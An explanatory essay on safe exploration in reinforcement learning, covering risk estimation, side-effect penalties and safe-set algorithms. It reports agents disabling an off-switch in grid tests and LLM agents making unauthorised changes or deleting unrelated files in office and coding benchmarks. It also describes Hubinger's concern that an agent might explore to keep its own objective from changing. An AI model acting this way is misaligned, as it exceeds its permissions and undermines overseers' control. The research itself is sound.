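A fair objection is that nobody would choose priors like these. Leike and Hutter concede that their construction of the indifference prior is unnatural, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime grows. But an agent can also get stuck with a much more ordinary prior, as happens in bandit problems. In the earlier example with two plans, an agent that puts q at 11% never leaves the known plan, so it will still put q at 11% after a thousand repetitions, even if the true risk is zero.

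The punishment doesn't have to last forever either. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a dogmatic prior can lock in a Bayesian agent even in an ergodic environment if the agent looks only a limited distance ahead, because a penalty that outlasts its horizon is as bad for it as a permanent one. An agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes can escape in such environments, because any period of exploration becomes short compared with the time it has to benefit.

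*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats a standard remedy for a dogmatic agent, which is to give it an extra reason to explore, for example by Thompson sampling. This helps an agent whose fears are groundless. But Cohen and colleagues examine three of the best-known agents with such a component, including one based on Thompson sampling, and find that all three try everything. In a world where the agent's fears are justified, the remedy therefore exposes it to the traps it feared. The agent can't work out how cautious to be by reasoning alone, because that depends on what its world is like.

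### What a short safe record proves

One safe use of a risky action rules out a fixed trap, but several safe uses are only weak evidence against a danger that returns with every use, like the falling rocks.

If the risk per use is p, the chance of n safe uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher risk would make n safe uses even less likely. When n is above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, which medical statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the drug doesn't cause that effect.

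| Safe trials in a row | 95% upper limit on the risk per trial | Chance of surviving that many trials if the risk is 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 5% |

An agent needs 299 safe trials, with no failures, to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on an action's risk below 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* discusses a similar calculation for other levels of confidence, and at 99% the agent would need 459. If the danger is fatal, the agent can't safely collect this evidence itself, because with a true risk of 1% per trial it would have a 95% chance of dying before it finished the 299 trials.

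An agent with ten repetitions left can't learn much about a small risk in this way. Ten safe crossings of a pond are compatible with a 26% risk on each crossing. A Bayesian agent would combine the record with its prior, but after only ten trials its estimate would still depend mostly on the prior. If it began by considering every risk between 0 and 1 equally likely, it would now put the risk of the next crossing at 1/12 and its chance of surviving another ten at 52%. If it began with good reason to believe that the risk was about 1 in 10,000, ten safe crossings would barely change its estimate.

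These figures also hold only if the risk is the same every time. Ten safe crossings in January are weak evidence about the ice in March. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how carefully researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients. A repetition that looks safe on the day may cause damage that appears later.

An owner with many robots is in a better position to learn the risk. If 300 robots each cross once and the risk is 1%, the owner can expect to lose three and learns as much as a single robot would from 300 crossings. But the owner has to count the robots that don't come back, because a record kept only by survivors never contains a fatal accident.

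### Finding unsafe actions that the agent survives

The problem becomes much easier if the agent survives its accidents. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit problem in which each lever has its own fixed probability of causing damage when pulled, and the agent sees whether damage occurs. The aim is to find every unsafe lever, regardless of the rewards the levers give.

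In the strictest version, a lever is unsafe if it can cause damage at all. The agent picks at random from the levers it hasn't ruled out and permanently drops a lever the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a safe one. If an unsafe lever causes damage with probability 0.1, the agent pulls it ten times on average before dropping it.

For example, suppose there are ten levers, two of which each cause damage with probability 0.1 per pull. If the agent picks uniformly at random among the levers still on its list, it takes 140 pulls on average to find both. About 20 of those are pulls of an unsafe lever, and two cause damage. If damage were fatal, the agent would die at the first accident, after 50 pulls on average, and never find the other unsafe lever.

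With K levers, M of them unsafe, the expected number of pulls is at most

(1/(λ × d)) × [M + (K − M) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)],

where d is the lowest damage probability among the unsafe levers. The number λ measures how evenly the agent explores and is 1 when it picks evenly. Castellano and colleagues go on to replace the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M with log(M + 1), which is slightly too small, but the expected number of pulls is still finite.

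A finite number can still be far too large for a short task. With ten repetitions left, the agent in the example will usually finish without seeing any damage and with both unsafe levers still on its list.

A designer will often tolerate a small risk, for example damage on up to 10% of pulls. The agent can't drop a lever at the first accident, because an acceptable lever also causes damage sometimes. Castellano and colleagues use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The agent keeps a running score for each lever that compares how well two damage rates, the limit μ and a slightly lower rate μ − ε, explain the results so far. Damage raises the score and a safe pull lowers it a little. The agent drops the lever when the score reaches log(1/α), where α is the designer's maximum acceptable chance of dropping a lever whose damage rate is μ − ε or less.

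With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, each accident adds 0.69 to the score, each safe pull subtracts 0.05, and the agent drops the lever when the score reaches 3.0. Five accidents in a row would be enough. By a rough calculation, the agent drops a lever that causes damage 20% of the time after about 35 pulls, and one just above the limit after about 150.

The designer can find unsafe levers sooner by raising α or ε, but the agent will then also discard more of the acceptable ones. A larger ε also widens the range just below the limit where the test gives no guarantee about a lever. Castellano and colleagues confirmed this trade-off in a simulation with 1,000 levers, about half of them unsafe. They argue that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, which may differ only slightly from other actions. In an earlier paper, *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano,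 Bazerque and Mallada (2020) say that another algorithm can look for high payoffs among the remaining levers.

The guarantee requires the agent to keep giving every remaining lever a reasonable chance, to notice damage, and to be able to carry on afterwards. One pull must not affect the outcomes of others. In the strictest version, each unsafe lever's probability of causing damage must also be above some fixed minimum. Castellano and colleagues say that unsafe events during training are unavoidable with this method.

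They extend the result to tasks with several steps, where an action may lead to damage only later. Their program marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage directly or can lead to a state in which every action is unsafe. It again finds all the unsafe actions in a finite expected number of trials. That number is higher when there are more states and actions, when harmful outcomes are rarer, or when damage takes longer to appear. But this proof assumes that the program can test any action in any state at any time, which amounts to a reset before every trial.

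Their robot experiment also used resets. A simulated robot learned to avoid the walls of a square room and an obstacle in the middle. Each run ended when it crashed or after 100 steps, and the next began from a random position. After two million runs, it had a map of the unsafe actions. In a later navigation task, a robot using this map reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while one without it reached the goal in 49 of 100 after 20,000 practice runs. A real robot learning this way would need someone to repair it and put it back after each crash.

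## What if the harm falls outside the agent's own task?

An agent can learn by trial which actions are unsafe only if it notices the damage they cause. When the damage falls on somebody else, the agent's own record may show nothing unusual.

Suppose the unfamiliar plan in the invented example takes a delivery robot across a neighbour's field. There is a 5% chance that a water pipe lies just below the surface. If it does, the first crossing will break it and cost the neighbour 200, and later crossings will do no further damage. The robot's own payoffs are the same as before.

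### A correct calculation that leaves something out

An agent that ignores the pipe expects to gain 1.2N − 2.8 from probing, so it probes when N is at least 3. The expected damage is 0.05 × 200 = 10. An agent that counts this damage expects to gain 1.2N − 12.8, so it should probe only when N is at least 11.

| Repetitions left (N) | Gain from probing, damage ignored | Gain from probing, damage counted |
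|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | −9.2 |
| 6 | 4.4 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 9.2 | −0.8 |
| 11 | 10.4 | 0.4 |

From N = 3 to N = 10, the agent calculates its own payoffs correctly but still makes the wrong choice for everyone taken together. Better estimates of those payoffs wouldn't help, and neither would more experience. If an owner sends 100 such robots across 100 different fields with six repetitions left each, the robots will earn about 440 more than with the known plan, so the owner's accounts will show a success even though the neighbours lose about 1,000.

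Unlike a trap, the broken pipe is a one-time loss, so the gains from a long enough task can outweigh it. But the owner gets the gains and the neighbour bears the loss, so adding the two together is easier to defend if the owner pays for the pipe.

### Damage that appears after the last repetition

The robot may behave wrongly even if its owner has to pay for the damage. Suppose the robot breaks a pipe that leaks slowly, and the bill for 200 arrives five repetitions later. The robot subtracts the bill from its payoff only if the bill arrives before the job ends, because the robot's terminal value is zero.

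With three to five repetitions left, the robot probes at once because any bill will come too late to count. With six left, probing at once would lose 5.6 on average, but using the known plan once and then probing gains 3.2, because the bill will again arrive after the job is over. For any N from 6 to 13, the robot does best to wait until five repetitions remain. Probing at once and risking the bill is better only when N is at least 14.

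The usual advice to probe immediately or not at all fails here, because the robot can time its probe to avoid the bill. A short horizon reduces what the agent can gain from exploring, but it also removes a reason to be careful. If the designer includes unpaid bills in the terminal value, the expected damage is 10 no matter when the robot probes. The break-even horizon is then 11 again, and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

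*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to a robot that receives one task at a time. In one example, the robot has to clear a block out of the way. If it plans only for the present task, it puts the block in a region needed for the next task and has to move it again. If it also estimates the effort required for later tasks, it puts the block somewhere harmless, which takes slightly more effort at first.

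### What should the agent's effects be compared with?

To set a terminal value by hand, a designer has to think of the pipe in advance. Several researchers have instead looked for a general charge for side effects, which the agent could calculate without a list of things to protect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, writes the agent's reward at each step as

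task reward − β × d(present state; baseline state),

where d measures how far the present state departs from a *baseline*, and β sets how much that matters. The formula allows necessary effects if the task reward is large enough. A robot that gets a high reward for an omelette will still break eggs.

The starting state is the obvious baseline, but it makes the agent responsible for changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With some versions of d, an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. The paper calls this *interference*.

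The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. It avoids interference but can lead to *offsetting*. In another test, the agent gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it off to break. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

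The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. The agent receives a penalty for each effect once, when it causes the effect, so it has no reason to undo the rescue.

Whether the agent should probe depends on how many times it is penalized for the same harm. Suppose the penalty for a broken pipe is 200. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty once and should probe when N is at least 11. With the inaction baseline, it could incur the penalty in every repetition for as long as the pipe stayed broken. The expected penalty would then be 10 per repetition against a gain of 1.2, so the probe would not be justified at any horizon.

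### Relative reachability

The paper's own measure, *relative reachability*, counts the states that the agent's action has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there. A discounted version also gives a lower score to states that take longer to reach. If s is the present state, s′ the baseline state and S the set of all states, the measure is

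d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over every state y in S, of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Suppose that after the pipe breaks, the robot can still go everywhere it could before, but nobody can mend the pipe. The pipe is intact in half of all states and broken in the other half, so breaking it makes half of them unreachable and d is 0.5. With β = 400, the penalty for breaking the pipe is 200. There is no penalty for a harmless detour that the robot can reverse, at least in the undiscounted version. Relative reachability can therefore allow a useful probe, provided β is about right.

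In a simulated grid where a box blocks the way, relative reachability led the agent to push the box aside instead of into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed because both moves made that impossible. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability also passed the sushi and vase tests. However, the experimenters tuned β using a score that reflected what the designers really wanted and that the agents never saw. A designer who doesn't know about the pipe can't tune β this way.

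The measure also counts the states that become unreachable rather than individual losses. With ten separate pipes, the first break puts half of all states out of reach, the second puts half of the remainder out of reach, and so on. Breaking all ten therefore scores only about twice as high on this measure as breaking one. The paper suggests giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback.

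Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a robot driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so the robot would not be penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent choosing its first probe has no earlier moves to learn from. The agents in these experiments used their past moves, over thousands of restarted runs, to work out which states they could reach. They could learn not to push the box into the corner after doing it in training. A robot in a real field would need a prior about pipes before the penalty could influence its first probe.

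### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with other goals the agent might have had. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With "nothing" standing for taking no action, the agent's reward becomes

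task reward − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing)].

For example, suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 8 and 11 has a penalty of λ × (2 + 1)/20, or 0.15λ. The idea is that an action that greatly changes the agent's prospects for many unrelated goals probably also affects the goal its designers should have given it.

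The agent is penalized for gains in its ability to pursue goals as well as for losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. But penalizing gains can also discourage exploration. If the agent's knowledge counts as part of its state, it is penalized for learning about a shortcut that is useful for many goals. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* makes a similar point about desirable changes in general.

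Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet that was already moving. The full method passed all five tests. Relative reachability, which they ran with the inaction baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three. In the crate test, as few as five random auxiliary goals prevented the side effect, even though none of them referred to crates.

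The method can still miss delayed effects. In the off-switch test, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, waiting loses little value because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996 and a single auxiliary goal of staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, although staying on is worth 250. The full version avoided this by using a perfect model to predict effects several steps later.

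A large λ causes a different problem at the end of the task. Reaching the goal ends the run, so every auxiliary goal becomes worth 0 and the penalty is λ. If the reward for the task is 1, finishing it is worth 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. Unlike an agent with zero terminal value, which ignores what happens after its last step, this agent avoids the last step itself.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. An agent given a single random auxiliary goal completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

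A designer still has to choose λ. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a target. A long-run guarantee is of little use to an agent with six repetitions left, and the method doesn't raise λ until after the first pipe has broken.

### Keeping future tasks possible

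The third proposal builds in a terminal value. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They add a reward for how easily the agent could carry out an unknown future task from its present state:

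extra reward = β × D × the average, over possible future tasks i, of E[γ^nᵢ].

Here nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then. The agent receives the full reward when it finishes, so it has a reason to be careful even on its last repetition.

Without a baseline, the agent interferes again, because sushi that somebody eats can't be used in later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. They replace nᵢ with the larger of the two agents' step counts, so the real agent gets no credit for doing better than the idle one. They prove that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere.

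The results show the average number of unwanted effects per run. The last two columns are for puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
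| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| For future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The approximate version uses a neural network and could handle the largest puzzle, but it was less reliable.

Comparing with inaction since the start also catches some delayed damage that the stepwise baseline misses. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what would happen by default, so the agent has no reason to close it. An agent that compares with inaction since the start does have a reason. The drawback is that offsetting returns, and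 the task reward has to be written so that the agent doesn't put a rescued vase back on the belt.

Chance events remain a problem. If a visitor knocks over the vase on 10% of days, the agent should compare each day with what would have happened on that same day. It can only do this with a simulator.

The method could allow the probe across the field if β set the penalty for a broken pipe at about 200. But Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value at which the agent still completes its present task. An agent with a reliable known plan can complete its task without probing, so this approach could set β high enough to rule out every probe that carries even a small risk of lasting damage.

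All three measures use what the agent can still do as a proxy for what other people have lost. If the neighbour has no water for a week and then mends the pipe, everything may be reachable again, even though the week was miserable. None of the measures counts damage to a pipe that the agent's model of the world leaves out. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only harmful changes, which the agent estimates by imagining their consequences. This removes the penalty for improvements, but the agent still has to imagine the right consequences.

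### Comparing with what the agent was allowed to do

Recent tests of language-model agents often compare the agent's actions with its permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user authorised, and any other change, apart from some routine bookkeeping, counts as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about the outage, the comment counts as collateral damage.

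Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This overstates how often an agent did the job and also caused damage, because some requests were deliberately ambiguous and had no goal to check, so they automatically counted as successes. On the clear requests, the figure was 4.1%. The overall rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of their goals.

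*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) looks for the same combination in coding agents, such as an agent that deletes unrelated files while finishing a job. It calls this *harmful success* and warns that the finished job may reassure users who would otherwise have checked for damage.

A permission list avoids the problem with baselines, and breaches are easy to detect. But the number of breaches doesn't measure harm, because a needless comment on a ticket and a confidential email to the wrong person each count as one unauthorised change. The list also ignores N, so an unlisted probe is a violation whether two repetitions remain or two thousand, no matter how much everyone might gain from the result.

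### When other agents share the benefit

An agent can also probe too little because it ignores what others would gain. With six repetitions left and the pipe counted, the probe loses 5.6 on average. Suppose a second robot has five repetitions left on the same route and will learn the result. It can use the new plan if the payoff is 14 and ignore it otherwise, so it gains 5 × 1.2 = 6 on average. Counting both robots, the probe gains 0.4 on average.

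The two robots have eleven repetitions between them, which is the break-even horizon for one robot that counts the damage. When agents share what they learn, N is the total number of repetitions that can use the result, whoever performs them. A robot that ignored both the pipe and the other robot would also have probed, but only because those two errors happened to offset each other.

With many agents, the loss from too little exploration can be large. Suppose 100 robots use the route one after another, each with two repetitions. Each robot would lose 0.4 on average by probing, even if it ignored damage to the pipe, so none of them probes. If the first robot probed and told the others the result, together they would gain 200 × 1.2 − 12.8 = 227.2, counting the damage.

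Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study whether agents can avoid this if each makes several decisions and so has some reason of its own to explore. One of their examples is people who make a few attempts at a task with an AI system and share what worked. Their model has two actions with unknown success rates. Each agent in turn sees all earlier results, then makes a fixed number of choices, planning them to get the best expected result for itself. It can also skip a choice, and each attempt carries a small penalty, so that nobody explores without something to gain.

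They prove that, however many choices each agent has, the agents have a positive probability of giving up on the better action after a limited number of tries and never returning to it. Regret averaged over the prior therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents. This holds whether agents care about the total, the best or the worst of their results, as long as the costs are small enough.

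The earlier example of a known action with success rate 0.6 shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent has four repetitions and considers every success rate for the unfamiliar action equally likely. The first agent tries it. If the action fails, its expected success rate drops to 1/3, and four repetitions are too few to make another try worthwhile for any later agent. There is an 8% chance that the unfamiliar action is better but fails on its first try. In that case, every later agent uses the worse action, although each is choosing sensibly for itself.

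Some groups do better. If payoffs never vary and each agent cares only about the better of two tries, the first agent tries both actions and everyone learns which is better. Economists have also studied agents who live forever and watch one another's results. Each of these agents can eventually find the best action alone, but they explore less than they should because each would rather let the others do it. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that when agents have only a few decisions each, someone outside the group has to encourage exploration. Other researchers have designed ways for online platforms to do this. But if a platform rewards robots for trying new routes and ignores the pipes they break, the robots will break more pipes while gathering information.

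### Exploring within an episode and across episodes

Reinforcement-learning researchers divide training into *episodes*, runs of steps that usually end with a reset. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes *within-episode exploration*, which helps the agent later in the same episode, from *across-episode exploration*, which helps only in later episodes. In the original example without the pipe, if an agent has two repetitions per episode and cares only about the present episode, it loses 0.4 by probing. If it will remember the result for ten episodes and cares about all of them, it gains 21.2 by probing.

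Ordinary training methods reward an agent for each episode separately, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward in one episode to explore for the benefit of later ones. The training program usually supplies that exploration, for example by replacing a small share of the agent's actions with random ones. Hubinger argues that random exploration is safe on average if the agent's usual behaviour is safe and the training environment is safe on average, which engineers can arrange. Random actions can still lead into a trap, so safety on average is weaker than never making a serious mistake.

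He is more concerned about exploration that the agent has learned to do. An agent with a fixed objective of its own could want training to make it better at pursuing that objective, but not to change the objective. It might then explore across episodes for its own purposes rather than its designers'. Critics doubt that methods that optimise one episode at a time would produce this behaviour. The distinction between optimising within one episode and across several is less clear for an agent that keeps learning while it works, because what it tries now affects how it behaves later.

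Caring about later episodes also affects how careful the agent is. A robot that will use the same field next week has a reason not to ruin the track it drives on, but it has no reason to protect the neighbour's pipe unless its objective includes the neighbour's loss.

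## What can be learned while staying within actions known to be safe?

An agent can explore while avoiding traps and damage if it stays inside a *safe set*, the actions or states that it has good grounds to treat as harmless. Those grounds can't come only from its own trials, because an excellent action and a fatal one look the same before the first try. They might come from a map, a limit on how quickly conditions change, a record of past successes or a cautious plan.

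In an early workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel describe three ways to restrict exploration. A designer can require that the agent always be able to return from wherever it goes. For a chemical plant that experiments with its settings, the designer can instead set a minimum payoff, so that revenue keeps covering expenses. A helicopter can be restricted to speeds and angles from which, according to experienced pilots, it would still land safely if someone shut off the controls.

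### Exploring only where there is a way back

In the later version of their work, Moldovan and Abbeel concentrate on getting back. The agent explores until a recall time T, which may be random or fixed in advance, and then tries to return to its home state. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy for which

probability of reaching home from the state at time T ≥ δ,

where the designer chooses δ, the safety level. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

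The agent needs a single return policy that works in every world it thinks possible. Suppose a robot knows that one of two tunnels leads home and the other is a dead end it can't leave, but doesn't know which is which. A way home exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it. Safety also depends on the whole policy, not just on which states the agent visits, because a road that is safe enough to cross once may be too dangerous to cross fifty times.

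Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard. Their program therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check. It replaces the uncertain effects of each action with their average and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty, so it never overestimates the probability of return. It then finds the best policy for returning, and then the best exploration policy that meets the condition. The penalty can be too large. In one small test, the program estimated the danger at twice its true level and so explored less than it could have.

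Even so, the restriction can help an agent learn more. In simulated grids where agents could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, unrestricted agents often trapped themselves early, and restricted agents saw more of the map. A larger simulation used terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The table shows how far uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

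| Safety level (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average of its beliefs without the penalty did as badly, even with δ set at 0.98. The rover with δ at 0.70 learned the most, but few owners would accept a 30% chance of losing it. With δ at 1, the rover couldn't explore at all.

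An agent can't use the constraint to decide whether a permitted probe is worth making. In the invented example with a trap, δ = 0.95 permits a probe with a 5% risk, which is worthwhile only if at least five repetitions remain. It forbids a probe with an 8% risk even when a thousand repetitions remain, although that probe would break even with nine. A short task also calls for a stricter constraint, under which the agent must be able to return within a set number of steps. Moldovan and Abbeel mention this version but don't test it.

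As with ergodicity, the result depends on what the state description includes. If the description includes only the robot's position, the constraint doesn't protect the neighbour's water pipe.

### Growing a safe set from a safe start

The rover could use a map of probable heights to judge places it hadn't visited. SafeOpt, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), starts with less information. It needs at least one action known to be safe and an assumption that similar actions have similar effects. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where doctors can begin with patterns that resemble ones they know to be harmless and gradually try less similar ones.

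Let h be the lowest acceptable value of some safety measure, and let L be the fastest rate at which that measure can change with distance (a *Lipschitz constant*). If the agent is confident that the value at a point x is at least l(x), it can treat another point x′ as safe when

l(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

In an invented example, a robot needs 10 cm of ice to cross a pond. It knows that the thickness changes by at most 2 cm per metre and that its sensor is accurate to within 1 cm. At the bank it measures 16 cm, so the ice there is at least 15 cm thick. Even if the ice thins as fast as it can, it will still be 10 cm thick 2.5 metres out. The robot can therefore walk 2.5 metres and measure again. The table shows what happens if the ice thins by only 0.8 cm per metre and each reading is exact.

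| Distance from bank (m) | Reading (cm) | Lower bound (cm) | Safe up to (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| 4.9 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

The steps get shorter, and the robot never gets past 6.25 metres, although the ice would hold it as far as 7.5. If the ice is thick again on the far side, the robot won't find out. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe actions and eventually comes close to the best action it can reach in this way, which may be worse than the best safe action overall.

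Whether the method saves time overall when N is small depends on how many readings the agent can take per repetition. Suppose the pond is 20 metres wide and the ice is 16 cm thick throughout, so the robot needs eight readings before it can cross. Each reading takes 1 minute, and the shortcut saves 4 minutes per trip. If the robot can use each reading immediately, it can take all eight and cross on the first trip, which saves time overall if N is at least 3. If someone has to analyse each reading at the depot after the trip, the robot gets only one reading per trip and can't cross until the ninth, so N must be at least 11. Both figures assume that the ice is good.

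### One round with a return condition

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can choose any safe action at any time. A robot on a pond has to walk to the next point and back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, add this restriction in an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads but not which places are safe. Its prior is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves or surfaces in which nearby points tend to have similar values, so a measurement at one point also reduces uncertainty around it. Each round has five steps:

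1. The agent calculates a confidence interval for the safety of every state. It keeps the overlap with earlier intervals, so a state never loses its place in the safe set.
2. It uses the lower ends of these intervals and the Lipschitz constant to find further states that are safe enough.
3. It keeps only those that it can reach in one step from the previous safe set and from which it can return through other safe states.
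4. Among the states it may now visit, it looks for those where a good reading would show that yet another state is safe.
5. It goes to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and starts the next round.

The third step would matter if the pond had a ledge that the robot could slide down but not climb. Even if the ice below were thick enough, the robot would have to stay above until it had found another way back up.

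Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover couldn't leave. In 525 rounds it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return condition quickly got stuck. Another version required a way back but ignored the slope limit, so its map showed every place as reachable. It crossed the crater's edge and then attempted an unsafe move. A version without the fourth step stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

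### When the smoothness assumption is false

Suppose a warm spring under the pond has thinned the ice to 5 cm at a point 2 metres from the bank. The robot takes a correct first reading and applies the rule correctly. It still falls through on its way to the second reading, because the ice thins faster than 2 cm per metre and nothing the robot had measured could have shown this.

A larger L would make the robot safer but slower. With L at 10 instead of 2, it could move only half a metre after the first reading and would need 40 readings to cross a pond with 16 cm of ice throughout. If it could stop only at points a metre apart, it could not leave the bank with any L above 5.

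SafeOpt's confidence intervals also depend on B, an upper bound on the unknown function's *norm*, which roughly measures how large and jagged the function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that setting B too low can easily lead to unsafe choices, while setting it far too high can leave the algorithm stuck. It argues that engineers currently have no way to derive a valid bound from what they reasonably know about a real system. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that SafeOpt has no formal safety guarantee in practice, whatever fixed value someone picks for B.

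Even with a valid B, the proved intervals are very wide. They extend √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/p).

Here t is the number of the measurement, p is the acceptable probability of ever making an unsafe choice, and γ measures how much t measurements could reveal. With γ = 1 and p = 0.05, the first interval already extends about 90 standard deviations each way. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that all known earlier implementations replaced the proved values with rules of thumb, usually a constant of 2, and so lost the guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues also used a rule of thumb in their rover test. They aimed for safety in each round rather than over the whole run, so the risk could build up over the 525 rounds.

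The 2025 work proposes basing safety only on a limit on the sensor's error and a Lipschitz constant, as in the pond example. Engineers may find these easier to judge, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the result. Some assumption about the unmeasured points is still needed, because readings alone cannot rule out a narrow warm spring between the measured points.

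### Guaranteeing a share of the known payoff

An agent that knows little about its surroundings may still know what its usual plan pays. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. If the known plan pays μ₀ and the company will accept a fractional loss of α, the requirement after every repetition t is

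total expected payoff so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The difference between the two sides is the agent's *budget* for exploration. Each use of the known plan adds αμ₀ to the budget. With μ₀ = 10 and α = 0.1, each use adds 1, so the budget is 3 after three uses and 30 after thirty. A probe with a reward of 6 reduces the budget by 3, because the requirement rises by 9. The table shows how many times the agent must use the known plan before its first probe.

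| Acceptable loss (α) | If a probe pays at least 6 | If a probe pays at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 19 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 1 | 4 |

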